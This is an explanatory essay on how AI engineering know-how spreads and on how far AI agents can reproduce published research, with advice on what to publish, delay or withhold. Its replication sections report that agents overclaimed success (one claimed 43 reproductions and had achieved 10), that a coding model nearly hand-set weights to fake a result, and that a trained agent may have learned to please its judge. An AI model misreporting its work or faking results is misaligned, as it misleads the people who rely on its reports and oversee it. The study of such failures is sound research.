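Still, the idea of dividing up know-how is useful. The weapons designer who failed to write a textbook was trying to set down everything in advance. He might have found it much easier to answer a younger colleague's question about one puzzling result. Experts can often explain what is relevant to a particular problem even if they could never list everything they know. This works best for what Collins called relational knowledge, which could be written down but hasn't been.

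### Where software differs from weapons

Machine learning lacks several of the difficulties in these histories. A copied program is identical to the original, whereas weapons makers found that batches of material always differed slightly and that documents never described a part exactly enough. An engineer who changes a small model can learn from a test score within minutes or hours whether the change helped. People who work on AI can also discuss most of their problems openly, unlike members of a secret weapons programme.

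The largest training runs are more like weapons tests, because few organisations can afford to repeat them. One of MacKenzie's interviewees complained that a test showed only the combined effect of everything that had happened, so several explanations could fit the same data. Engineers face a similar problem when the loss jumps halfway through a training run.

Machine learning engineers have better ways to investigate a problem than weapons designers do. A nuclear explosion destroys the instruments closest to it, while a training program can record almost any number inside the model. Engineers can also return to a saved checkpoint and rerun training with one thing changed. For a group that can pay for the trials, even the hardest part of machine learning is therefore probably easier to learn by trial and error than weapons design.

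The time needed to learn the work also differs. A weapons designer needed up to ten years, whereas Cottier's hypothetical team for matching GPT-3 needed only two years of experience between its members. The comparison is rough because the weapons designers were improving on the best existing designs, while Cottier's team would only have been catching up. Training a model better than any other may take much more experience.

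### Five ways for know-how to travel

Know-how in machine learning spreads through people, documents, software and finished models. Each carries something different.

| Channel | What it carries | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Staff changing employers | Judgement, and memories of what failed | The old employer's code, data, computers and team |
| Training guides and logbooks | Settings, procedures and known mistakes | The ability to diagnose a new problem |
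| Open-source training software | Working solutions, including choices nobody wrote down | The reasons for those choices, and the compute |
| Open weights | The finished model's abilities | How to train the next one |
| Distillation | Some of another model's abilities | Broad knowledge and the methods behind it |

### People

People carry the knowledge that is hardest to write down. In the 1930s, physicists who wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, could read many papers by its inventor's group in Berkeley. But Dennis reports that they often needed help from somebody who had worked there. The physicist Merle Tuve brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure that his cyclotron would work.

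AI companies compete for people with engineering know-how. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earned around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries were about twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living. Some researchers move to companies with less compute, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI, but others move to organisations with more, especially from universities to industry. Staff movement may therefore spread know-how without helping weaker groups catch up.

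One hire may also be less useful than the cyclotron story suggests. The weapons designers depended on colleagues to check their judgement, and research on companies has found that know-how held by a team is hard to move. An engineer who knew how to fix a failing run at one company may have relied on its monitoring software and on a colleague who understood the network. Several people hired from the same team would presumably bring more of its know-how with them.

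Epoch AI also describes how researchers gossip and how outsiders piece together methods from public information. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, even though little information was available. But such copying does not remove the need for experiments. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They would have less reason to run so many experiments if they could learn everything they needed from their rivals.

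A company that restricts publication can spread know-how by accident. If researchers leave for a rival because they cannot publish, the rival may gain their judgement as well as the idea in the unpublished paper. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

### Guides and code

Meta's OPT-175B logbook is unusual because it records mistakes. Most training guides explain a procedure that works, and some are now complete programs. Willison's *nanochat* (2025) describes one by Andrej Karpathy, whose roughly 8,000 lines of code cover everything from training a small language model to chatting with it on a web page. At its release, four hours on a rented eight-GPU machine, at about $24 an hour, was enough to train a model that could hold a conversation.

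Other guides describe progress one small change at a time. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists individual changes made in the GPT-2 speed competition, the time each one saved, and where to find the code. Six engineering changes saved about nine seconds in total, one of them by loading data while the processors were doing other work. Anyone can now read in an afternoon about tricks that an experienced engineer might once have learned over years at one company.

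Readers may still not know why the code was written the way it was. In the comments on Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, one person asked why a standard component had no adjustable weights. Another asked him to document the data mixture and how the results changed with compute. People can run the program without these answers, but they probably need them to change it or train a much larger model.

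Software for large clusters has the same strengths and limits. Nvidia first released Megatron-LM, its program for dividing a model among many GPUs, in September 2019. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who rebuilt GPT-2, later said that with this code and enough money a high school student could do it. Developers of at least four models with 20 billion weights or more, including OPT-175B and BLOOM, built on Megatron-LM. Sid Black, who used it to train EleutherAI's largest model, found that it ran very fast but was frustrating and slow to extend.

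Black's experience supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that tools bring new problems, but tools can also improve until most users need little skill. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. When it was new, each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a standard machine and train people to use it. Software for training AI models also seems to be getting easier to use, although engineers have to adapt it whenever they get a new kind of chip.

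### Weights and distillation

Released weights can reach many more people than training know-how does, especially when anyone can download them. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people (range 200 to 3,000) could have obtained the weights of OPT-175B in its first year. The core teams he could count, across several models of this kind, had 73 members in total.

A model's weights do not show how its developers cleaned their data or recovered from a failed run. A group that has only downloaded models will still depend on somebody else to train the next one.

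*Distillation*, in the loose sense now common, means training one model on another's outputs, which works even when the other model's weights are secret. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The table gives their scores on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

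| Model | Weights used for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model kept 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 per cent of its score on AIME. Distillation therefore works better for some tasks than for others, and Epoch AI thinks it saves the most compute when a developer wants only a narrow ability. This is worrying for direct misuse, because someone with one harmful purpose does not need a model that is good at everything.

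Some of these gains may be narrow. Epoch AI warned that distilled models may do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere, particularly at recalling facts. Distillation also transfers little of the know-how behind the original model. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task will probably still have to do its own reinforcement learning, and build the training environments and software for it. Hugging Face's attempt to copy R1 is consistent with this, since the team finished the distillation but never reported completing the reinforcement learning.

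The owner of a model has some control over this channel, because it can limit how much each customer uses or keep its best model for selected customers.

### Diffusion cascades

These channels also reinforce one another. Cottier used the term *diffusion cascade* for the process in which only one group can build a model at first, and others release tools, datasets and smaller models that gradually fill in what everyone else is missing. OpenAI did not release its software for training GPT-3, so Nvidia's engineers had to spend time working out how to train models of that size efficiently. They published their code, and Meta could then start from it.

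A simple model shows why a cascade is hard to judge one release at a time. Suppose that a team must solve ten separate problems to repeat a training run and has an 80 per cent chance of solving each. Its chance of solving them all is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$$

A public dataset removes three of the problems, which raises the chance to $0.8^7$, or 21 per cent. A software release then removes four more, which raises it to $0.8^3$, or 51 per cent. The dataset appears to have added 10 percentage points and the software 30. But if the software had come first, it would have added 15 points and the dataset 25.

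The effect of a release therefore depends on what is already public. Early releases look almost harmless, while a late one can look decisive even if it solves fewer problems than the earlier ones. Real teams can also try again after a failure, so a missing tool is more likely to delay them than to stop them.

Cottier thought that secrecy was the obvious way to slow a cascade. A developer would have to protect its training software, datasets and infrastructure details as well as the model, and ideally hide the model's existence. But he suspected that information leaked between leading laboratories anyway.

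He expected models about as good as GPT-3 to spread faster, but thought his findings might not hold for later, more advanced models. This distinction matters because a cascade mostly helps people reach a level that the leading developers have already passed, although a dangerous ability may still be dangerous after it becomes cheap.

### From $43,000 to $73

GPT-2 has been through the whole process. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's comparison of the two costs. OpenAI used 32 of Google's AI chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour:

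$$32 \times 168 \times 8 = \$43{,}008$$

By January 2026, nanochat needed 3.04 hours on one machine with eight GPUs, which costs about $73 at $24 an hour, roughly 600 times less. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggested how this fall in cost might divide into four factors. The table lists these factors and adds each one's share of the total on a log scale and what a newcomer has to do to benefit from it.

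| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Share | What a newcomer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold | 28% | Rent newer chips |
| Better learning algorithms | 5-fold | 25% | Run the code |
| Optimisations | 2.5-fold | 14% | Run the code on similar chips |
| Better data | 8-fold | 33% | Download the dataset |
| All together | 600-fold | 100% | |

Byrnes offered these figures only to check that his wider account of progress was plausible and did not test them. Other combinations would also multiply to 600.

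If these estimates are roughly right, part of the fall in cost comes from know-how that somebody has made explicit. Cheaper hardware doesn't count as such know-how, at least for the person renting it. Optimisations are the clearest case, since they are engineers' skill at using particular chips, written down as code, but they account for a factor of only 2.5. Better data arguably counts too. GPT-2 was trained on pages linked from Reddit, while nanochat used a public collection of educational web pages that its makers had selected much more carefully. Anyone can now download the product of their judgement about what makes good training text. Optimisations and data together account for a factor of 20, or 47 per cent of the total fall on a log scale. The algorithms were mostly published ideas, although somebody still had to find out which ones worked well together.

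There is some direct evidence that data matters this much. In March 2026, switching to a newer public dataset from Nvidia alone cut nanochat's training time by 27 per cent, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. At the same rental price, the run would cost about $48.

The comparison also somewhat overstates the new model's ability. Karpathy's model matched GPT-2's average score on 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and training on educational text helps models do well on such tests. A model can match that score and still be worse than GPT-2 at continuing an arbitrary web page.

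Neither cost includes the work that came before the final run. OpenAI paid its researchers to develop GPT-2, and many of nanochat's improvements came from the speed competition. A newcomer gets the results of all that work for free. The fall in the price of a training run therefore doesn't capture most of how much easier the know-how has become to get. The Brown students had to guess at OpenAI's filters in 2019, while a nanochat user can run one script. AI agents can build on the same public work. Prime Intellect found that they were very good at combining known methods in the speed competition, but needed people's earlier records to keep improving.

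All of this know-how concerns a small model that trains on a single machine, so it leaves out most of what made OPT-175B difficult.

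## Whether AI agents can supply the missing know-how

AI agents, models that work through long tasks by themselves and write and run code, can already do some of the engineering needed to use a difficult paper. A newcomer may therefore no longer have to hire someone with experience or wait for a tutorial. If agents can do enough of this engineering, many execution-limited papers will become idea-limited for anyone who can pay for the computing. Researchers have tested this by asking agents to reproduce the results of published papers.

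### Rebuilding papers without the authors' code

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from 20 papers from ICML 2024, a large machine-learning conference. An agent gets a paper, some clarifications from its authors, internet access and one GPU, but it may not look at the authors' code. It has to write a program that reproduces the paper's results. The testers then run this program on a clean machine, which makes it harder for the agent to fake results by typing in numbers.

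One author of each paper helped to write a marking scheme for it, and together the schemes contain 8,316 items. Each item asks whether the code for some step looks correct, whether that step ran, or whether a result matches the paper's. A language model marks the items, and the score is a weighted sum:

$$S = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the agent's work satisfies item $i$ and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. An agent can therefore earn substantial credit without reproducing any result.

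In April 2025 the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 per cent, and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2 per cent. Most of the models stopped early, with a message that they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop early, o1's score rose to 24.4 per cent. The programs that agents submitted ran for 5.5 minutes on average, against a limit of 12 hours.

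Eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning tried four of the papers under similar conditions. On three of them, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, compared with 26.6 per cent for o1. The model was ahead at first because it wrote a lot of code in the first hour, but then it hardly improved, and the people overtook it after about a day. The people were also allowed to use AI assistants, so this compares an agent alone with experts who had some AI help.

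### What the score of 93 per cent measures

Developers reported much higher PaperBench scores in 2026, but on Code-Dev, a lighter version of the test in which the marker reads the agent's code and nobody runs it. The scores in the table come from Starace and colleagues, Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), and figures that Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, published in August 2026.

| Model | Code-Dev score | Reported by |
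|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43.4% | Starace and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.5% | *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.7% | *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.9% | *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3% | Qwen |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% | Qwen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | Qwen |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% | Qwen |

The 93 per cent should therefore be compared with o1's 43.4 per cent, not the 21 per cent reported in the news at launch. Even so, the best score more than doubled in 16 months.

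Some of the rise may not be real. Qwen used a different model as the marker, and the authors' code for nearly all the papers is online, where newer models may have learned from it. The lighter test is also a poor guide to the full one. Across o1's attempts, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.48, and the best-fitting line was

$$\text{full score} = 0.45 \times \text{Code-Dev score} + 0.05$$

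This gives 47 per cent for a Code-Dev score of 93 per cent. That may well be too low, because the line describes one model from 2024 and newer agents are probably better at getting their code to run. Even so, correct-looking code is only part of a replication.

### Recovering one exact number

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) set agents a stricter task. Before any agent started, they chose one result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, usually from the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's main claim. One paper's target, for example, was an accuracy of 79.42 per cent on a set of satellite images. The agent had to reproduce that number, within a stated tolerance, by running an experiment itself. It could use the paper and anything its authors had released.

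| What the authors released | Best agent | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Code and data, but no weights | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| No code, though the data was public | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 of 33 (15%) |

Salunkhe and colleagues did not test the strongest agents available. They left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and they gave each of the four agents they tested only one attempt per paper. The best current agents would probably do better, but this study doesn't show by how much.

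More compute would not generally have prevented the agents' failures in the study. Each paper came with a budget of GPU time large enough for the chosen experiment, and failed attempts used only 29 per cent of it on average. For the papers with the largest budgets, 96 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU, the agents used 6.2 per cent of their allowance and succeeded once in 48 attempts.

Many of the agents seem to have lacked judgement. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was to code the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 46 runs, the agent carried out the wrong experiment. Agents that succeeded usually ran the authors' own program where there was one. Where they had to rebuild something, they tested it against one of the paper's numbers before spending GPU time on it. Experienced engineers do this out of habit, and a paper would rarely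 mention it.

Some failures had causes other than bad judgement. In 24 runs the agent could not get the necessary software to work. In 76 others it carried out the right experiment but missed the target, possibly because of chance, different hardware or an error in the paper. No person tried the same papers on the same machines, so the study cannot separate these explanations. The papers with large budgets may also have been more complicated.

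Agents also judged their own results unreliably. They claimed success in 128 runs, but the model that graded their work confirmed only 73. One agent, MiniMax-M2.7, claimed 43 reproductions when it had achieved 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, claiming 19 when it had achieved 27.

### How 93 and 15 per cent can both be right

The two tests reward different things. Suppose that reproducing a result takes $n$ independent decisions and that an agent gets each one right with probability $q$. A test that gives credit for each decision will award a score of about $q$, while a test that requires the exact result will be passed with probability $q^n$. With $q = 0.93$ and $n = 26$,

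$$0.93^{26} \approx 0.15$$

An agent could therefore score 93 per cent for its separate pieces of code and still reproduce only 15 per cent of results. Real decisions are not independent, and some mistakes hardly matter, so this shows only that the two figures are compatible. RECLAIM also used weaker agents and newer papers, and had no clarifications from the papers' authors, all of which would widen the gap.

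Agents' scores also depend on which papers a test includes. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, recent models have nearly solved CORE-Bench, an older test in which agents rerun released code. But CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code was known to work.

Code-Dev overestimates how much an agent could help an attacker, because it gives credit for code that may not run. RECLAIM underestimates it, because it requires a close match to the published number, when most of the improvement would often be enough for an attacker. On papers with code but no weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got at least a partial result 67 per cent of the time and a full reproduction 27 per cent of the time. The share of papers that an agent could make useful to a malicious reader probably lies between its rates of full and at least partial success.

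### How an agent can recover tacit knowledge

Developers can build some of the know-how that agents lack into the software around them. Li and colleagues' system, PaperRepro, has a separate procedure for each kind of tacit knowledge in their definition.

For relational knowledge, the system starts with papers cited by the target paper that have public code. Several language models rank these by how useful their code is likely to be, and the system keeps the highest-ranked. It then sorts the components that the target paper needs into those it can copy, must adapt or must write. If two cited papers offer the same component, the system favours the more relevant paper and gives a bonus to code that needs no changes.

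To supply somatic knowledge, an AI agent runs its implementation of the paper's method and reads the error messages, training log and test scores. It compares the scores with those in the paper, changes the code and tries again, much as an engineer watches a run and adjusts it.

To capture collective knowledge, it groups papers with similar implementations, reproduces several from each group, and records the recurring patterns in notes. It consults these notes when it works on a new paper from the same group. A newcomer normally learns such conventions by spending time in a subfield, but anyone with a copy of the notes can reuse them.

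On 40 test papers from three fields, the system's results fell short of those from the authors' own code by 10.04 per cent on average. That is close enough for many purposes, but it might not pass a test like RECLAIM. On the satellite images, a shortfall of that size would lower accuracy from 79 per cent to about 71. The system also had the published scores to aim at, which somebody developing a new method lacks, making it harder to know when the program is right.

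### Training an agent to replicate

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the laboratory Inherent tried to teach a model the judgement itself. They made 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers, used 242 for training and kept 68 for testing. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one graph removed and must reproduce it by running the experiment. It gets a seventh of one GPU for an hour, so it usually has to design a smaller experiment that still tests the paper's claim.

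The agent, Faraday, has 27 billion weights and passes much of the coding to GPT-5.5, a far larger model. Falck and colleagues trained it with methods given earlier as examples of idea-limited results, so published ideas helped to produce an agent that makes other papers easier to use. They started from one of Alibaba's open models, trained a low-rank correction to it, and compared eight attempts at each task using a variant of DeepSeek's formula.

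On the held-out tasks, Faraday scored 6 per cent higher on average than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8 per cent higher than GPT-5.5 working alone. In one training task, a small network failed to learn, and the coding model was going to set the network's weights by hand to produce the right graph. Faraday stopped this and found training settings that worked.

The scores need some caution because the same judge, a version of GPT-5.5 with a marking scheme for each task, scored Faraday both in training and in the final comparison. Faraday may partly have learned to produce what the judge scores highly. Human experts preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases, but these were cases in which the judge had scored Faraday well ahead.

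In a side experiment, Falck and colleagues had another model rewrite GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times, using the judge's comments on earlier attempts. The final instructions listed the mistakes that GPT-5.5 kept making, but its score barely changed. Training gave Faraday something close to what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge, which written instructions did not give GPT-5.5. Unlike a person's know-how, this knowledge is stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

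### Papers written for agents

Authors could also make the agent's job easier by including more detail in their papers. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) examined 8,921 items that experts considered necessary for reproducing 23 papers. The papers fully specified only 45.4 per cent of them. Missing settings, such as learning rates, made up about a quarter of the gaps.

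One proposal is to replace the paper with a package of files for agents. The package contains the claims and the reasoning behind them, the code with an explanation of every setting, the raw results, and a record of what the researchers tried, including what failed. In a test with 150 tasks from 15 papers, an agent succeeded 64.4 per cent of the time when given these packages, compared with 57.4 per cent when given the ordinary papers and their public code. The difference was largest on the hardest tasks, at 8.5 percentage points.

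The comparison was not quite fair, because Liu and colleagues built the packages partly from the experts' marking schemes, which contained details the other agent didn't have. The result reflects this extra information as well as the better format. This matters little for judging hazard, since the fuller release still made the work easier to repeat.

Working with AI agents could lead laboratories to publish more about their failures. Few groups have published a record of failures like Meta's OPT-175B logbook. But researchers' conversations with agents preserve most of their decisions in writing, and Liu and colleagues built software that automatically turns these conversations into a record. If many groups published such records, readers would get some of the know-how that now moves only when people change jobs. In tests on open-ended problems, notes on earlier failures sped agents up, but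 they could also keep a capable agent from trying something new.

### What agents still cannot provide

Agents can supply much of the know-how for small experiments, but very little of the compute or data that execution also requires.

| What a reader may lack | What an agent can do |
|---|---|
| Code for a method that the paper describes | Usually write it |
| Working software and debugging | Often manage it in small experiments |
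| A field's standard practice | Recover much of it from other papers' code |
| A sense of what to check before going on | Show it sometimes, but not reliably |
| Compute | Use it more efficiently, but not provide it |
| Private data | Clean public data or write substitutes |
| Experience of failures at full scale | Repeat what others have published |

The last row covers the problems that made OPT-175B so difficult. The largest budget in RECLAIM was 96 GPU hours, while training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million, about 29,000 times as many. Falck and colleagues also tried eight larger tasks, and Faraday did better than Claude on five of them, but the limit of eight hours on eight GPUs was still tiny compared with DeepSeek-V3's training. None of these experiments tests whether an agent could rescue a training run that goes wrong after three weeks on 2,000 GPUs.

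An agent can read Meta's logbook and other published accounts in seconds, so it will avoid some known mistakes. It cannot look up the cause of a loss spike that the engineers never understood. It could experiment, as PaperRepro does, but at this scale each experiment is expensive. Large companies could train agents on years of private logs, which might give those agents know-how that outsiders can't get unless the companies sell access.

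Companies' own accounts suggest a similar division of labour. Salunkhe and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that the companies' researchers increasingly have agents run experiments but still decide for themselves which results to trust. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) put none of the three models at the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called it at the launch the automated research intern he had been waiting for. His remark isn't a measurement of what the model can do, but all the replication scores above come from older models, so they probably understate what agents can do now.

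### Running the formula again

In the earlier worked example, publishing the large training method made only 1.6 of 10,000 readers capable, partly because just 2 per cent had the know-how. If agents raise that chance to 0.5 and the other inputs stay the same, the hazard formula gives

$$10{,}000 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 = 40$$

This 25-fold increase assumes that compute and know-how are independent. In the more realistic version, half of the readers with enough compute already had the engineers, so publication made 40 readers capable without any agents. Even perfect agents could at most double this to 80, because the compute needed for work at the largest scale is still scarce.

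Agents help much more with methods that are hard to program but cheap to run. Suppose half of the 10,000 readers can afford the GPU time. This is a reasonable guess for papers like those in RECLAIM, where 96 hours at $2 an hour would cost $192.

| | Large training method | Method that runs on a rented GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having the compute | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Capable readers added, know-how at 0.02 | 1.6 | 80 |
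| Capable readers added, know-how at 0.5 | 40 | 2,000 |

Here the full 25-fold increase is plausible, because people can rent a GPU without knowing how to use it well. A reviewer could have called the cheap method execution-limited for nearly everyone before agents, but agents make it much more like the prompting trick, which made 7,200 readers capable.

The value of 0.5 is an assumption. The best measured rate on papers without code is 15 per cent, for one attempt by an agent that was not among the strongest. An attacker could use a better agent, try several times and accept a rougher result, all of which raise the chance of success. Many papers also come with code, which raises it further.

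Agents may also find ideas by themselves. If agents raise the chance of getting the idea without the paper from 0.2 to 0.6, publication adds half as many readers in every cell of the table. More people can then use the method, but publication accounts for a smaller share of them.

### Papers that are already public

A group that published a difficult method in 2022 may reasonably have expected that hardly anyone could use it. Readers now have AI agents that might help them carry it out, and the group cannot take the idea back.

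Agents also score higher on older papers. Falck and colleagues saw this in every agent they tested, and suspected that models learn more about a paper once other people have written about it. Another possible reason is that older experiments tend to need less compute. If the first explanation is right, a paper becomes easier for agents to use as more is written about it, even if the agents themselves don't improve.

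Cheap replication also makes it easier to find the minority of published ideas that are worth using. A malicious reader used to need a lot of skilled labour to do this. The average run in RECLAIM cost $12.21, including GPU time. At that price, somebody could have an agent try to replicate 1,000 neglected papers for about $12,000. Most attempts would fail, and the agent's reports would be unreliable, but the search would no longer need a team of engineers.

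AI agents are most likely to increase the hazard of old papers whose methods are still useful, need few resources to run and are difficult to implement. They add little to a simple prompting trick, which nearly everyone could already use. Other methods lose their value when better ones replace them or defenders fix the weakness they exploited. Defenders can also use agents, for example to reproduce an old attack and check whether it still works.

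A company that rents out an agent keeps some control over it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company monitors all outside use of the model with tools, although it looks more for misbehaviour by the model than for dangerous projects by customers. Open weights allow no such monitoring. Qwen has released the weights of the model on which Qwen3.8-Max is based, so a model of roughly that ability will remain available whatever Qwen later decides. The model has 2.4 trillion weights, which take up 1.2 terabytes even at four bits each. Few people own enough GPUs to run it, but hosting companies can run it and charge for access.

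In Sytsma's economic model, as the cost of a capability falls, the number of people who want it rises further above the number a government is willing to tolerate, and enforcement takes more work as that gap grows. Export controls and limits on renting computers raise the cost again, which mainly deters people for whom the capability was barely worth having. In the model, these measures delay the spread of the capability but may not contain it permanently.

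The model is deliberately simple and does not predict how long the delay would be. Agents that can turn an old paper into a working program would lower costs further, and chip controls would do little to slow them when the program needs only one rented GPU.

Sytsma recommends using any time the controls provide to prepare defences and to guard the other things needed to turn an AI capability into harm. For a biological weapon, these would include materials and laboratory equipment, which an agent cannot download.

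## What to publish, delay or withhold for each kind

Authors can release the parts of a result separately, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, so they seldom have to choose between publishing everything and nothing. For results that a reviewer already considers hazardous, the table gives a default for each part. Most results are not hazardous, and authors can publish them.

| Part of the release | Idea-limited result | Execution-limited result |
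|---|---|---|
| News that it works | Delay it if people could guess the idea from it | Publish it quietly, since publicity can prompt well-equipped rivals to start |
| The idea | The main decision: state it now, later or never | Usually publish it |
| Settings and code | Withholding them achieves little once the idea is public | Delay or withhold them |
| Training logs | They rarely matter | Delay or withhold them, since they show how to recover from failures |
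| Weights | Judge them separately, since readers can often use another model | Review them most strictly, since they let readers skip the training |

The right-hand column applies if the worry is misuse by people without large clusters. If the worry is that leading laboratories will build dangerous models sooner, the left-hand column applies, because the result is idea-limited for them.

### Whether and when to state the idea

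Once someone states a simple idea, readers need nothing else from the authors to use it. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could use Kojima and colleagues' five-word sentence without seeing their code. For a result like that, the authors' main decisions are whether to state the idea, when to state it, and whom to tell first.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, found more support for requiring authors to share a high-level description of their methods than for requiring them to share code, training data or the trained model. That preference suits execution-limited results but not idea-limited ones, where the description is the hazardous part.

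One compromise is to tell defenders first. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for how often this works. It concerns the release of model weights, but it can also be applied to a method. Suppose that defenders put a fix in place at an average rate of $\mu$ per year, and that attackers obtain the idea by other means at a rate of $\lambda$. If the authors tell defenders now and everyone else after $\tau$ years, the chance that a typical defender is ready before an attacker has the idea is

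$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

If attackers have a 50 per cent chance of finding the idea within a year, $\lambda$ is 0.69. A company that takes two weeks on average to patch its chatbot has $\mu = 26$, so a one-month head start works 87 per cent of the time. If the fix takes two years on average, as it might when millions of people have to change their habits, one month works only 4 per cent of the time and a full year only 29 per cent. A head start is therefore worth giving for a prompting trick that a few companies can block, but is much less useful for a method of imitating voices. The formula leaves out leaks by people who are told about the idea early, and short ideas are the easiest to leak.

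Authors who withhold an idea may also have to hide the problem they are working on, because competitors with enough AI agents may need to know only the problem to solve it. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in September 2026 that even a rumour about someone's research problem can set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it. Tao feared that researchers would stop sharing promising directions, which would seriously damage the field in the long term.

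### How much the details help

The details matter more for an execution-limited result. Cottier estimated that knowing all of GPT-3's settings would save a group about 8 per cent of the compute needed to replicate it, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 20 per cent. He also estimated that if OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI would have finished its model with 20 billion weights about two months sooner, but Meta would have finished OPT-175B only about two weeks sooner. He guessed that EleutherAI lost about four weeks because it had neither a large enough dataset nor the code to prepare one.

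These are one person's guesses, but they suggest that withholding code delays a small, part-time group by months and a large company by weeks. AI agents that can write a program from a description probably shorten the delay further.

Released weights matter less to leading developers than to others. Cottier concluded that access to older models' weights probably did little to help leading developers build better models, because a lack of compute and skilled staff held them back more.

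Withholding a model's weights limits access to an ability only until people can download a comparable model. Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open models perform about as well in cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, a developer that withholds its weights delays open access to comparable hacking ability by about half a year, which may be enough time to fix some software.

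### What a delay gains

Some developers have also delayed the paper itself. Cottier estimated that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper seven months after it finished training the model, about four months later than it could have. DeepMind published its paper on the 280-billion-weight model Gopher 12 months after training, about nine months later than it could have. Both companies seem to have waited partly so that people could understand or reduce potential harms before access widened. Cottier had little confidence in the exact figure for GPT-3, but thought it likely that both delays had slowed other groups significantly.

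OpenAI also announced GPT-3 quietly, with a deliberately boring paper and no blog post. Searches for the model stayed low for about six weeks and peaked in late July 2020, after early users showed on Twitter that it could write working code.

A delay affects readers differently depending on what they lack. Take a laboratory that already has the compute and the engineers. If it finds the idea independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, a delay of $\tau$ years keeps the idea from it for an average of

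$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda\tau}}{\lambda}$$

years. With a 2.5 per cent chance of discovery each year, a nine-month delay gains 8.9 months. At 50 per cent it gains 7.0 months, and at 90 per cent only 4.3.

A reader without the compute can't reproduce the result until the paper is out and they can afford the work. If they won't be able to afford it for three years, delaying the paper by nine months doesn't slow them down. Most readers of the GPT-3 and Gopher papers were in this position, so the delays mainly affected a few well-equipped rivals.

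As know-how becomes easier to get, many readers will have the skills to carry out an idea sooner. More of them will then lack only the idea itself, so delaying its publication will affect more people. If a method is hard to program but cheap to run, researchers who would once have described it and kept the program private may now have to delay the description.

A delay also helps only if somebody uses it to prepare defences. Otherwise, the authors just give the same details to a larger number of capable readers later. Commey recommends tying a defenders' head start to milestones such as tested patches, and stating in advance what would reopen the decision, such as a comparable foreign release or a sharp fall in costs. A much better AI agent would be another good reason to reconsider withholding a method.

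### Should safety researchers keep their ideas private?

AI alignment researchers have argued about this more than most, because they fear their own results could help others build dangerous systems. In a 2024 forum post, one of them argued that nearly all insights about AI should stay among trusted alignment researchers. Far more people, with more resources, work on making AI capable than on making it safe, so they are likely to gain more from a published idea. The writer therefore urged researchers to ask whether a result helps alignment more than capabilities, counting even small effects, and warned that drawing attention to an idea can do harm even if it is already public. No good system existed for sharing such work privately, so the writer advised researchers to keep it to themselves.

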